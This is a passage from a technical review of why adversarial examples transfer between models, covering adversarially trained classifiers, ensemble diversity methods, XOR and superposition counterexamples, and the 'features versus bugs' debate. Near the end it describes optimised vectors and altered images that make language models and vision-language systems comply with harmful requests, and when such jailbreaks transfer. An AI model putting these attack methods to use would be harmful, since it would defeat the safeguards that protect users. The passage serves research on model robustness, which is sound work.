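Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tried to separate shared weaknesses from two other causes of high transfer, large perturbation budgets and fragile target models. For their main results, they used an l-infinity budget of 4/255, compared with 16/255 in many studies, and 500 photographs that all the compared models labelled correctly. Their attack repeated the gradient step on one source model and used no techniques designed to improve transfer.

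The attack fooled its source model, an ordinary ResNet-50, on every photograph. The same perturbations fooled ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, on 3.4% of photographs, and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B on 1.4% and 3.6%, for an average of 2.8% across the three. Specialised attacks did better, but the best of six averaged only 14.3%.

These figures are far below the 95% that Tramèr and colleagues reported between two MNIST networks, but the experiments differ in more than model size. The MNIST networks were both fully connected, and the budget was several times the distance to the boundary. In the 2026 test, the source and targets had very different designs, which Hwang and colleagues had found to reduce transfer most.

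Training can matter more than architecture for whether attacks transfer. Wang and colleagues paired an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. Perturbations made on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one on 0.4% of photographs, and perturbations made on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%.

### Correcting for the target's own robustness

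A transfer figure of 0.4% could mean that the two networks have different weaknesses, or only that the target has few weaknesses to share. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the success of the transferred attack by the success of the same attack computed directly on the target:

normalised transfer = success by transfer / success of a direct attack on the target

If a direct attack fools the target on 20% of photographs and a transferred attack fools it on 10%, the transferred attack has a normalised score of 50%. The table applies the formula to the results at 4/255. The last two rows show the highest and lowest scores among adversarially trained networks.

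| Source | Target | By transfer | By direct attack | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.4% | 32.2% | 1.2% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 5.6% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Adversarially trained Swin-B | Adversarially trained ViT-B | 13.6% | 42.0% | 32% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B | 1.4% | 14.2% | 10% |

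Four adversarially trained networks of different designs form twelve source-target pairs. Their raw success rates average only 5.8%, but their normalised scores average about 18%. Relative to how hard they are to fool, these networks share many more adversarial examples with one another than the ordinary ResNet-50 shares with the adversarially trained one.

The normalised score also counts perturbations that failed on the source, so it is not a transfer rate in the usual sense. A direct attack on the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B succeeded on 14.2% of photographs, and the same perturbations fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 6.8%. The transfer rate would be 48% if all the perturbations that fooled the ResNet-50 had also fooled the ConvNeXt-B, and zero if none had.

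Another possible explanation, which needs no shared directions, is that a few photographs lie so close to every adversarially trained network's boundary that almost any perturbation changes their label. If so, random noise at the same budget should also fool the networks on those photographs, which would be simple to check.

Wang and colleagues tested for shared directions separately, using what they call adversarial sensitivity maps. Each map assigns every pixel value +1 or −1 according to the sign of the gradient, or 0 if the gradient's magnitude is below a small threshold. They measured the similarity of two networks as the average cosine between their maps over 100 photographs. It was close to zero whenever at least one of the networks had not been adversarially trained, much as Liu, Chen and colleagues had found for full gradients ten years earlier. Among adversarially trained networks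 it was consistently positive, even between different architectures.

The maps suggest a reason, since they looked like scattered noise for ordinary networks but were concentrated on the object in the photograph for adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training seems to remove a network's sensitivity to arbitrary pixels, which differ from network to network, and leave its sensitivity to the object. That would also explain why perturbations transferred better from adversarially trained networks to ordinary ones than the reverse, because ordinary networks respond to the object too, along with much else.

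### What a large budget measures

At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the plain attack on the ordinary ResNet-50 still fooled the other three architectures only 6.2% of the time on average. When Wang and colleagues computed the attack on an adversarially trained Swin-B instead, it fooled the four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time. They conclude that a high success rate at this budget can come from general damage to the image, which would lower any model's accuracy without revealing a shared direction.

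The warning is sound, but the perturbation budget was the same in both cases, so size cannot explain the difference between 6.2% and 78.5%, and direction clearly mattered. A perturbation from an adversarially trained network may alter the parts of the photograph that all the networks use to recognise the object. The networks would then share a direction of weakness, but moving along it would be more like visibly changing the object than exploiting a hidden flaw. The class-mean shift on MNIST raises a similar difficulty because it left traces of a second digit.

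Requiring a particular wrong label is a stricter test, since general damage to an image rarely produces a chosen label. At 16/255, the best specialised attack from the ordinary ResNet-50 produced the chosen label on 11.7% of photographs on average, compared with 71.9% when any wrong label counted. At 4/255, the chosen-label rate was 0.3%.

Wang and colleagues also studied purifiers, which filter an image to remove perturbations before a classifier sees it. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, an attack computed through one purifier got past eight others and an undefended classifier 80.4% of the time on average. At 16/255 it succeeded every time, so the defences could not be told apart at that budget. All these systems used the same ResNet-50 after the purifier, so the result shows that the purifiers let similar perturbations through, but it is little evidence about whether separately trained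 classifiers have similar boundaries. Even with the shared classifier, attacks computed through simple blurring filters fooled the system with a stronger purifier, DiffPure, less than 8% of the time.

The pattern also appeared in systems that answer questions about images. Wang and colleagues kept the language model fixed and changed only the network that encodes the image. Perturbations made with the ordinary encoder changed the answers of systems with adversarially trained encoders in at most 0.6% of cases. The rate was 6% to 12% between adversarially trained encoders. Direct attacks succeeded only 13% to 14% of the time, so the normalised scores ranged from about 43% to 91%. These encoders all had the same architecture, which may be why they shared more vulnerabilities than the image classifiers did.

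The paper's subtitle, *One Breach Exposes the Family*, fits the purifiers much better than the adversarially trained classifiers. The plain attack, transferred between those classifiers at 4/255, would fail about 94% of the time. Their sensitivities are aligned, but each network is robust enough that alignment alone rarely produces an error when the perturbation is small.

### Training networks to have different gradients

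If training can bring sensitivities into line, it might also pull them apart. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi trained five networks together and averaged their judgments, with a penalty for having similar gradients. Their gradient alignment loss is

GAL = ln Σ exp(cos(∇J_a, ∇J_b))

where the sum covers every pair of networks a and b, and ∇J_a is the gradient of network a's loss at the input. The exponential gives the best-aligned pairs the most weight, so the formula is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine. Training minimises the networks' average loss plus λ times this penalty, with λ = 0.5. For five networks there are ten pairs, so the penalty is 3.30 if all the gradients are identical and 2.30 if they are all perpendicular.

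The penalty cannot fall much further, because five gradients, unlike two, cannot all point in exactly opposite directions. The squared length of the sum of N unit vectors is N plus twice the sum of their pairwise cosines. Since a squared length cannot be negative, the average cosine is at least −1/(N − 1), or −0.25 for five networks. At that limit the penalty is 2.05.

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested their ensembles with transfer attacks from a separately trained ensemble of five networks with the same architecture. The table gives results for ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 under the most damaging of five attacks at each l-infinity budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.03 is about 8/255. The third row is a version of ensemble adversarial training, which also trains the networks on perturbations made on another network.

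| Training | Accuracy without attack | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| Gradient alignment loss | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

The gradient penalty helped considerably at the smaller budget but lowered ordinary accuracy by about five points. Training on transferred perturbations helped more and lowered accuracy less. The two methods worked best together, so the gradient penalty must add some protection that the other method does not.

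All of these attacks came from a surrogate whose networks had no gradient penalty. Kariyappa and Qureshi did not test an attacker who knew about the defence and trained a surrogate with the same penalty, or one who had access to the ensemble and attacked it directly.

### Low gradient alignment and low transfer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, measured transfer within an ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the gradient alignment loss. For one pair, more than 80% of the adversarial examples that fooled one network also fooled the other, at a budget of about 8/255. Transfer rates were 60% to 70% with an earlier method that trains the networks to disagree about which wrong labels are likely. Penalising aligned gradients at the input had not kept the boundaries apart. This agrees with the 2016 ImageNet results, in which attacks with large budgets transferred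 substantially between networks whose gradients were nearly perpendicular.

Yang and colleagues' own method, also called DVERGE, works on features instead of gradients. It relies on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse. Suppose one image shows a cat and another shows a ship. The method alters the cat slightly until a layer inside network A responds to it almost as it responds to the ship. To a person it still looks like a cat, so the change reveals which small patterns A associates with ships. The method then trains the other networks to label this altered image as a cat. Each network takes its turn, so that all of them learn to ignore the patterns that fool the rest:

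minimise over network i: Σ J_i(x′_j, y), summed over every other network j

where x′_j is the cat as altered for network j, y is the label "cat", and J_i is network i's loss. This resembles adversarial training, but a network never sees perturbations designed for itself. It can therefore keep relying on fragile patterns, provided they differ from those of the other networks.

With this training, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one network also fooled another. Three accurate networks trained for the same task on the same photographs can therefore share very few adversarial examples at this budget. High transfer between ordinary networks results from how people usually train them.

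*TRS* (2021) addresses a different weakness of the gradient penalty. It penalises aligned gradients between each pair of networks and also trains the networks to be smooth, so that their gradients change slowly as the input changes. The first-order approximation is less reliable when gradients change quickly, because two networks can have perpendicular gradients at an image and nearly parallel ones a short distance away. Smoothness makes the cosine at the image a better guide to how aligned the gradients are across the whole perturbation budget.

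### Robust or only harder to attack by transfer

DVERGE's robustness depends on what the attacker can see. Yang and colleagues tested it with a demanding set of transfer attacks, counting an image as correct only if the ensemble labelled all 30 attacked versions correctly. DVERGE outperformed the earlier ensemble methods at every ensemble size, and adding more networks improved it further. It also outperformed them when the attacker had full access, but Yang and colleagues describe its robustness to such attacks as "still quite low". Its robustness to transfer attacks with large perturbations was also low.

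Earlier methods fared worse. Yang and colleagues cite *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr, Carlini and others, as evidence that ensembles trained with previous measures of diversity remained highly vulnerable. In *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022), Alam, Datta and colleagues likewise write that stronger attackers had defeated some ensemble defences and that others had not been fully evaluated. They propose adding a second classifier trained on images cut into blocks and shuffled, and they consider attackers who target both classifiers at once.

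If decision boundaries are flat, diversity among networks gives little protection against an attacker with full access. Suppose five networks each have a boundary at distance d from an input, and the attacker must fool three of them to win a majority vote. If the boundaries' normals are identical, a perturbation of length d is enough. If the normals are all perpendicular, the attacker combines three of them and needs √3·d, or 1.73d. The required length rises to 2.45d when every pair of normals has a cosine of −0.25, the lowest value that all pairs can share. Training the networks to have different gradients can therefore multiply the required perturbation by about 2.5 at most. If d is a tiny fraction of the perturbation budget, as it is for ordinary networks on photographs, the ensemble remains easy to fool.

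Adversarial training increases d itself. Yang and colleagues combined it with their method in ensembles of five networks. Compared with adversarial training alone, the combination was more accurate on ordinary images and more robust to transfer attacks, but less robust to large perturbations from an attacker with full access to the networks. They attribute this lower robustness to limited capacity, since a network that uses part of its capacity for fragile patterns the others do not share has less left for patterns that no small perturbation can reverse.

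## Accurate models whose adversarial examples do not transfer to each other

Yang and colleagues had to train their networks specifically to stop attacks from transferring. Tramèr and colleagues asked whether transfer is inevitable without such training. They tested the informal hypothesis that if two models are accurate on the same task and each is easy to fool, adversarial examples made on one also fool the other.

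If the hypothesis were true, keeping a fragile model's weights secret would not protect it from attacks computed on a substitute. A single pair of accurate models whose adversarial examples do not transfer to each other would disprove the hypothesis as a universal rule, though it could still hold for typical models. The two linear classifiers tilted 80 degrees in opposite directions are such a pair, but their dataset has only two points.

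### Models that use different inputs

Tramèr and colleagues begin with a thought experiment in which one model receives only the left half of each image, another receives only the right half, and either half is enough to identify the digit. An attack on the first model changes only the left half, because the model's gradient is zero on the right half. The second model's input stays the same, so the attack can't transfer, however large the perturbation is.

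Tramèr and colleagues expect that attacks on a model trained on whole images would still transfer to both half-image models. Suppose, for example, that the models are linear, each half-image model's boundary lies at distance d from an input, and the whole-image model adds their scores. The whole-image model's boundary then lies at distance 1.41d, and the shortest attack on it moves each half of the image by d, which is just enough to reach the other two boundaries. An attack that changes only the left half must be 2d long to fool the whole-image model.

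The thought experiment refutes the hypothesis only for models deliberately given different inputs, as Hooda and colleagues did by dividing images into spatial frequencies. Giving models different inputs also offers little protection against an attacker who trains a surrogate on whole images. A harder question is whether attacks can fail to transfer between models that receive the same inputs.

### A pattern that only one model can use

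Tramèr and colleagues first trained a linear model and a quadratic model to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST. Both were more than 98% accurate, and one-step attacks with an l2 budget of 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

They then set two pixels near the centre of each image to positive or negative values, with the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. This is an XOR pattern, named after the logical "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

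Suppose the two pixels, u and v, are each either a or −a. In a 7, the pair (u, v) is (a, a) or (−a, −a), and in a 3 it is (a, −a) or (−a, a). If the two patterns for each digit are equally common, u and v are each positive in half of the 3s and half of the 7s, so neither pixel alone gives any information about the label.

A weighted sum of the two pixels doesn't help a linear model either. With weights p and q, the pixels add pu + qv to the score. For 7s this is (p + q)a or −(p + q)a, equally often. For 3s it is (p − q)a or −(p − q)a, also equally often. So any weights raise the score for half the images of each digit and lower it by the same amount for the other half. Logistic regression's loss is convex, so lowering the correct label's score increases the loss at least as much as raising it by the same amount reduces the loss. If the signs are unrelated to the rest of the image, the best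 weights for both pixels are therefore zero.

A quadratic model can multiply the pixels. In the form f(x) = xᵀAx + b, let A have the value ½ in the two entries that pair u with v and zero everywhere else, and let b be zero. Then

f(x) = uv

which is a² for every 7 and −a² for every 3. The model labels every image correctly without looking at the digit.

After this change, both trained models were still easy to fool, but the attacks did not transfer between them. The usual one-step attack fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the centre pixels fooled the quadratic model.

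The paper describes the second attack as flipping the signs of the two centre pixels, but flipping both leaves their product unchanged, because (−u)(−v) = uv. The attack works if it flips only one. For the model f(x) = uv, the boundary lies where either pixel is zero, so the shortest attack moves one pixel by slightly more than a.

Following the gradient doesn't produce this attack. At (a, a), the gradient points along the diagonal, so a step against it reduces both pixels equally. Their product falls to zero when both pixels reach zero and then rises again, so the step never changes the label. This may be why Tramèr and colleagues attacked the quadratic model by hand. The class-mean shift also fails, because both pixels average zero in each class.

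The XOR case refutes the hypothesis for two models with access to the same inputs. However, it depends on a planted pattern that predicts the label perfectly and that a linear model cannot use. Two quadratic models would probably both learn the pattern, and reversing one pixel would fool both. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any natural dataset has a similar property.

Charles and colleagues found that attacks on neural networks often fooled linear classifiers, while attacks in the other direction rarely worked. They asked whether adversarial examples generally transfer from more flexible models to less flexible ones. The XOR pattern also shows that this can't be a general rule, because the attack on the more flexible quadratic model did not affect the linear one.

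### The cost of fooling both models

A single perturbation may still fool two models even when attacks on each fail to transfer to the other. In the XOR case, Tramèr and colleagues found that an attacker could fool both models by combining the separate perturbations for each.

The combined perturbation is longer than either one alone, but not much longer. If the linear model ignores the centre pixels and the quadratic model uses only those, the two perturbations change different pixels and are therefore perpendicular. If their l2 lengths are 1.5 and 2, the combination has length 2.5. In general, the combination of two perpendicular perturbations is at most about 1.41 times as long as the longer one. Under the l-infinity norm, it is no larger than the larger of the two, because they change different pixels.

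By contrast, a perturbation that fools both of the linear classifiers tilted in opposite directions must be nearly six times as long as one that fools either alone. The XOR case is therefore good evidence that attacks on one model can fail on another, but it gives little reason to think that using both models together would stop an attacker who knows about both.

### Networks that differ only in their random starting weights

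The linear and quadratic models could learn different things because they were different kinds of model. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) reports very low transfer between small networks of the same design, trained on the same kind of data.

Superposition means that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts' directions therefore cannot all be perpendicular, so a change in one concept also affects how strongly the network represents others. Stevinson and colleagues call this interference.

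In their toy task, each input value is a piece of evidence for one of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. The network first compresses the input x into m numbers, where m is smaller than k, and then computes a score for each class:

h = W_e x, z = W_d h

The networks were more than 95% accurate. To raise the score of class k above that of class j, the best perturbation with an l2 budget is proportional to

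W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where w_k and w_j are the rows of W_d that compute the two scores. Perturbations found by repeated gradient steps had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's label also altered the correct one.

A small example with four classes in two dimensions illustrates why such attacks may not transfer. Suppose the first network places classes 1 and 3 in opposite directions, and classes 2 and 4 in opposite directions at right angles to them. Its score for class 1 is x₁ − x₃, and its score for class 2 is x₂ − x₄. Given the evidence x = (0.7, 0.6, 0, 0), it correctly chooses class 1. Adding 0.15 to x₃ lowers the score for class 1 to 0.55, below the 0.6 for class 2, so the network chooses class 2 even though class 1 still has the most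 evidence.

A second network might instead pair class 1 with class 4 and class 2 with class 3. The same perturbation would lower its score for class 2 from 0.6 to 0.45, which would raise its confidence in the correct answer.

These two networks are also hard to fool at the same time. Both can rank class 2 above class 1 only if the input really contains more evidence for class 2. An attacker can still make them output different wrong labels by adding evidence for both class 3 and class 4. For this input, that takes a perturbation of about 0.65, compared with 0.06 to fool either network alone.

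Stevinson and colleagues controlled how similar the arrangements were by changing which inputs tended to be active together in the training data. Training tends to arrange classes that often occur together so that they interfere less. Strong correlations therefore push every network towards the same arrangement, whereas the arrangement is largely random when the inputs are independent.

For each type of data, ten networks were trained from different random starting weights, and all 45 pairs were compared. The cosines between every two class directions in a network form a list, and the similarity of two networks is the correlation between their lists. The table gives the range of average similarity over three network sizes.

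| Correlations in the training data | Similarity of arrangements | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each class tends to occur with its neighbours in a fixed circular order | 0.80 to 0.92 | 98% |
| Classes tend to occur in pairs | 0.25 to 0.47 | 33% |
| None | 0.17 to 0.18 | 5% |

The last row is a stronger counterexample than the XOR case in that the networks had the same design and the same information, and nobody had planted a pattern that only one of them could use. But the task is artificial in other ways. The networks are entirely linear and deliberately have too few dimensions, and their inputs are independent, whereas nearby pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated.

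The experiment is also imperfect evidence that similar arrangements cause transfer, because changing the correlations changed both the data and the networks. A cleaner test would compare similar and dissimilar pairs of networks trained on the same data.

Stevinson and colleagues found some of the same structure in image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the classes were arranged similarly in networks with different starting weights, and this arrangement predicted which other classes' scores an attack would change. The tests did not measure whether attacks transferred between networks.

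### Rotated representations

Two arrangements can look different and still be equivalent. Stevinson and colleagues prove that networks share their best attack directions if one network's internal representation is a rotated or reflected copy of the other's. Suppose a matrix Q performs the rotation, so the second network uses QW_e and Qw_k where the first uses W_e and w_k. Its best attack direction is

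(QW_e)ᵀQ(w_k − w_j) = W_eᵀQᵀQ(w_k − w_j) = W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. In fact, the two networks compute identical scores for every input, so they share every adversarial example and not only the best direction. The two four-class networks are different because no rotation turns one into the other: classes 1 and 3 are opposite in the first and perpendicular in the second.

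The rotated networks in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* are equivalent in the same way, but attacks on their internal features rarely transfer. When the rotation is random, an attack's effect on the second network equals its effect on the first times the cosine of a random angle, so the attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. With 512 internal dimensions, the chance that at least a fifth of the effect remains, in either direction, is below one in 10,000.

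The paper found the same pattern in language models. It optimised 80 vectors that, when placed before a harmful request, made a model comply. The vectors enter the network directly and do not correspond to words. They rarely worked on independently developed models but transferred consistently among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that had undergone different amounts and kinds of further training. Internal representations of the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 between these versions and below 0.05 between independently developed models.

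Centred kernel alignment, which Cox and Bunzel recommend for comparing surrogates, did not separate the two groups as clearly. Some pairs of independently developed models scored as high as 0.99. The measure ignores rotations, so a high score does not mean an internal attack on one model will point in a harmful direction in another.

The transfer hypothesis concerns changes to the input, so attacks on internal representations that fail to transfer don't refute it. But the paper extends its explanation to systems that answer questions about images. In 2024, Schaeffer et al. and Rando et al. both found that altered images which made one such system comply with harmful requests did not work on others. According to the paper, these images behave like attacks on internal representations because each system translates images into its own representation before the language model uses them. In support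 of this, attacks optimised on the translated image, using only the language model, did transfer.

The comparison is inexact because all the systems still receive the same pixels. If two of them computed the same function of those pixels, every altered image would affect both equally. The failures to transfer may therefore be a real case of different weaknesses, although the hypothesis was about classifiers.

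### Perturbations that spare chosen models

Two models can have different adversarial directions even when ordinary attacks transfer well between them. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) searched for perturbations that fool some models but not others. Their example is a self-driving car company that wants to disrupt a competitor's vehicles without endangering its own.

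Their attack maximises

L* = Σ λᵢL(fᵢ) − Σ λⱼL(fⱼ)

where L is a loss, the first sum covers the models to fool and the second covers the models to spare. The weights λ set how much each model counts. On ImageNet, an ordinary attack on ResNet-50 succeeded 99.9% of the time and also fooled VGG16 on 50.3% of images. With the new loss, it still fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, but VGG16 only 0.6%.

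If the boundaries are flat, this should be easy. When their normals are an angle θ apart, an attacker can reach the first boundary without moving towards the second by travelling d/sin θ, where d is the distance to the first. That is 1.15d at 60 degrees, and barely more than d for large image classifiers, whose gradients are nearly perpendicular. The attack also had a very large budget of 32 on the 256-step scale of pixel values.

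The result therefore refutes the idea that two networks' adversarial regions coincide, but not the transfer hypothesis, because ordinary attacks on the same networks transferred about half the time. Nakkiran had earlier looked for perturbations that transfer to no other model.

Sparing a model is much harder without its weights. When Wang and colleagues used a stand-in with the same design as VGG16, the attack fooled the real VGG16 on 26.3% of ImageNet images. With VGG11, a smaller network from the same family, as the stand-in, it fooled VGG16 on 39.9%. This method of preventing transfer itself relies on transfer, because a perturbation that spares the stand-in spares the real network only if the two have similar weaknesses.

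In another test, Wang and colleagues queried two target models to learn which perturbations fooled each, then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the perturbation alone. For images of a single class, it chose correctly among the four possible outcomes 91% to 92% of the time. This result suggests that many queries can make up for some of the information an attacker lacks without access to the target's parameters. Katzir and Elovici had concluded that such an attacker cannot reliably predict transfer.

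### Low transfer on real images

Researchers can also reduce transfer on real images without planting a pattern or limiting what each model sees. Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, first trained pairs of convolutional networks on MNIST whose weights were close together or far apart. The distance between the weights was unrelated to the transfer rate. In every pair, the two networks' features in a late layer were strongly correlated, so even very different weights had produced nearly equivalent representations.

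They then added a penalty for this correlation during training. This reduced transfer considerably with little effect on accuracy, but the benefit shrank as the budget grew. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a related method that also reduced transfer, in which the corresponding layers of different networks are made orthogonal. These experiments show that accurate networks for an ordinary task need not share most of their weaknesses, although they have to be trained to differ.

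Transfer can also be low between classifiers that were not trained to prevent it. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested eight such classifiers, which decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Most were more than 97% accurate. One attack repeatedly queried the target and used its scores to improve the perturbation. Another computed perturbations on a separately trained VGG11 network. The table compares the two attacks on five of the classifiers, with an l-infinity budget of 16/255.

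| Classifier | Accuracy under the query attack | Accuracy under the transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking ResNet20 | 2.0% | 99.0% |
| CaiT, a transformer | 50.0% | 100% |
| SVM | 50.0% | 59.8% |
| ResNet20 | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| VGG16 | 49.6% | 50.0% |

Half of the test images were filled bubbles and half were blank, so an accuracy of 50% could mean that an attack always works on one kind and never on the other.

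The spiking network, whose artificial neurons communicate in pulses, is the clearest exception to the hypothesis. It was accurate, and direct attacks fooled it extremely easily, but the transferred attack hardly affected it. The same method halved the accuracy of VGG16 and the ordinary ResNet20, so the perturbations were not simply too weak. These figures are not transfer rates, because they include any perturbations that failed to fool VGG11.

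The experiment used only one surrogate, and a different one might have produced attacks that transferred to the spiking network. Tramèr and colleagues also point out that an attacker who can copy the target closely enough by querying it does not need transfer between independently trained models, because any attack that fools the target directly can be computed on the copy.

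## Whether shared directions come from the data or from the models

Separately trained models may share adversarial directions and have similar decision boundaries because the data contain fragile patterns that every accurate model learns. If a model's adversarial directions instead arose by chance during its own training, attacks along them should fail on other models.

### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

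Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks transfer because of the data. In their account, the data contain patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Because ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, a model uses these patterns as readily as visible ones like ears or a tail. Models trained on different samples of the same kind of data learn similar patterns, so a perturbation that reverses the patterns for one model also reverses them for the others.

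In their terms, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

A useful feature is also robust if the average of y·f(x) stays positive even when perturbations within the budget make each value as low as possible. If that average is negative, the feature is useful but non-robust.

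Suppose two independent, normally distributed measurements distinguish two classes. The first averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Either measurement alone gives 84% accuracy, but an l2 perturbation of size 0.2 is enough to shift the second measurement's average from one class's value to the other's.

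The most accurate classifier uses both measurements and gives the smaller one ten times the weight. Its accuracy is 92%, but its boundary lies only 0.2 from each class mean, compared with 1 for a classifier that ignores the smaller measurement. Every model that learns this boundary has the same weak direction. Tanay and Griffin's overfitted SVMs also relied on low-variance directions, but their tilt increased test error, whereas here the tilt reduces it.

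Ilyas and colleagues suggest that Tramèr and colleagues found overlapping adversarial directions because these directions correspond to non-robust features that both models use in a similar way.

### Training on labels that look wrong

If adversarial perturbations really contain patterns that predict labels, a network should be able to learn from the perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this as follows:

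1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. They chose a target label for each training image. In one version the target was random. In the other it was always the next class in a fixed order, so every dog became a "frog".
3. They perturbed each image, with an l2 budget of 0.5, to make the network give it the target label.
4. They replaced the image's correct label with the target label.
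5. They trained a new network on these images only, and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images, including those from Restricted ImageNet, which sorts animal photographs into nine broad classes. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 10% or 11%.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
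|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed order is the harder test, because a network that learned from the visible objects would label ordinary dogs as frogs. The CIFAR-10 network gave ordinary images the next class's label only 16.2% of the time and the correct label 43.7% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations using an adversarially trained network instead, the new network mostly learned from the visible objects, giving the next class's label 65.5% of the time and the correct label 5.8% of the time.

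The higher accuracy with random targets is less reliable evidence. A perturbation can also slightly strengthen a robust feature, and with random targets nothing in the image outweighs that weak signal. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the perturbed images using only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with random targets, but only 6.8% with the fixed order. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leak could account for more than a third of the accuracy.

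Ilyas and colleagues also connected these patterns to transfer by training five network designs on the fixed-order images made with the ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones that, after ordinary training, were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The same pattern appeared when the researchers counted only attacks that produced a wrong label chosen in advance.

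Five designs is a small sample, and a design that resembles the ResNet-50 might both learn well from its perturbations and be easy for them to fool. The data also can't be the whole explanation, because all five networks had the same images to learn from, but some learned much more from them than others.

Wallace (2019) objected in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, used it to relabel the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In his view, the wrong labels contain information about how the first network makes decisions, so the new network partly copies it. If this copying is enough to explain the relabelling experiment, any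 perturbations that reliably fool the first network should produce equally good training data.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made perturbations that reliably fool one network but are useless as training data. He trained a source network f and ten others, all ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. For an image with correct label y and target label t, his attack minimises

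J_f(x′, t) + average of J_i(x′, y) over the ten other networks

where J is a network's loss for the given label. The attack pushes the source towards the wrong label while keeping the other ten on the correct one. Nakkiran then tried the perturbations on a newly trained ResNet-18 that the attack had not used, and repeated the fixed-order relabelling experiment with them.

| Attack and budget | Source gives target label | New network gives target label | Correct labels after relabelled training | Next class's labels after relabelled training |
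|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, l-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, l2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, l2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on the perturbed images learned to recognise the visible objects and label each one as the next class. They learned nothing useful about ordinary images from the perturbations.

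Some adversarial directions must therefore be specific to a single model. The new network had the same design and training data as the source, so a pattern useful for classifying that data should have affected it too. The perturbations must exploit something particular to the source, such as the leftover starting weights that Melamed and colleagues analysed.

The failure to learn is slightly harder to interpret than the failure to transfer, because the attack also rewards changes that make the other ten networks more confident of the correct label. A perturbation could therefore contain some patterns of the target class and cancel them with patterns of the true class. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that don't transfer, so his results show that they exist near most images, but not that ordinary attacks often find them.

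In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accept that adversarial examples can also be "bugs" of a particular model, and say they never meant to claim that the data are the only cause. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations extend their own result, since a new network learns least from the images that transfer least. Nakkiran's result also answers part of Wallace's objection. The source model gave nearly all of Nakkiran's images their assigned labels, but a new network trained on them did not recover the source model's behaviour, so labels that agree with a trained network are not enough by themselves to reproduce how it behaves.

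Nakkiran also devised a task with no fragile patterns to learn. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand an l-infinity perturbation of 0.9. A ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, so memorising the wrong labels created the weakness. Another network trained on a fresh sample, with different wrong labels, would presumably be weak in different directions.

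### How many adversarial examples use patterns in the data

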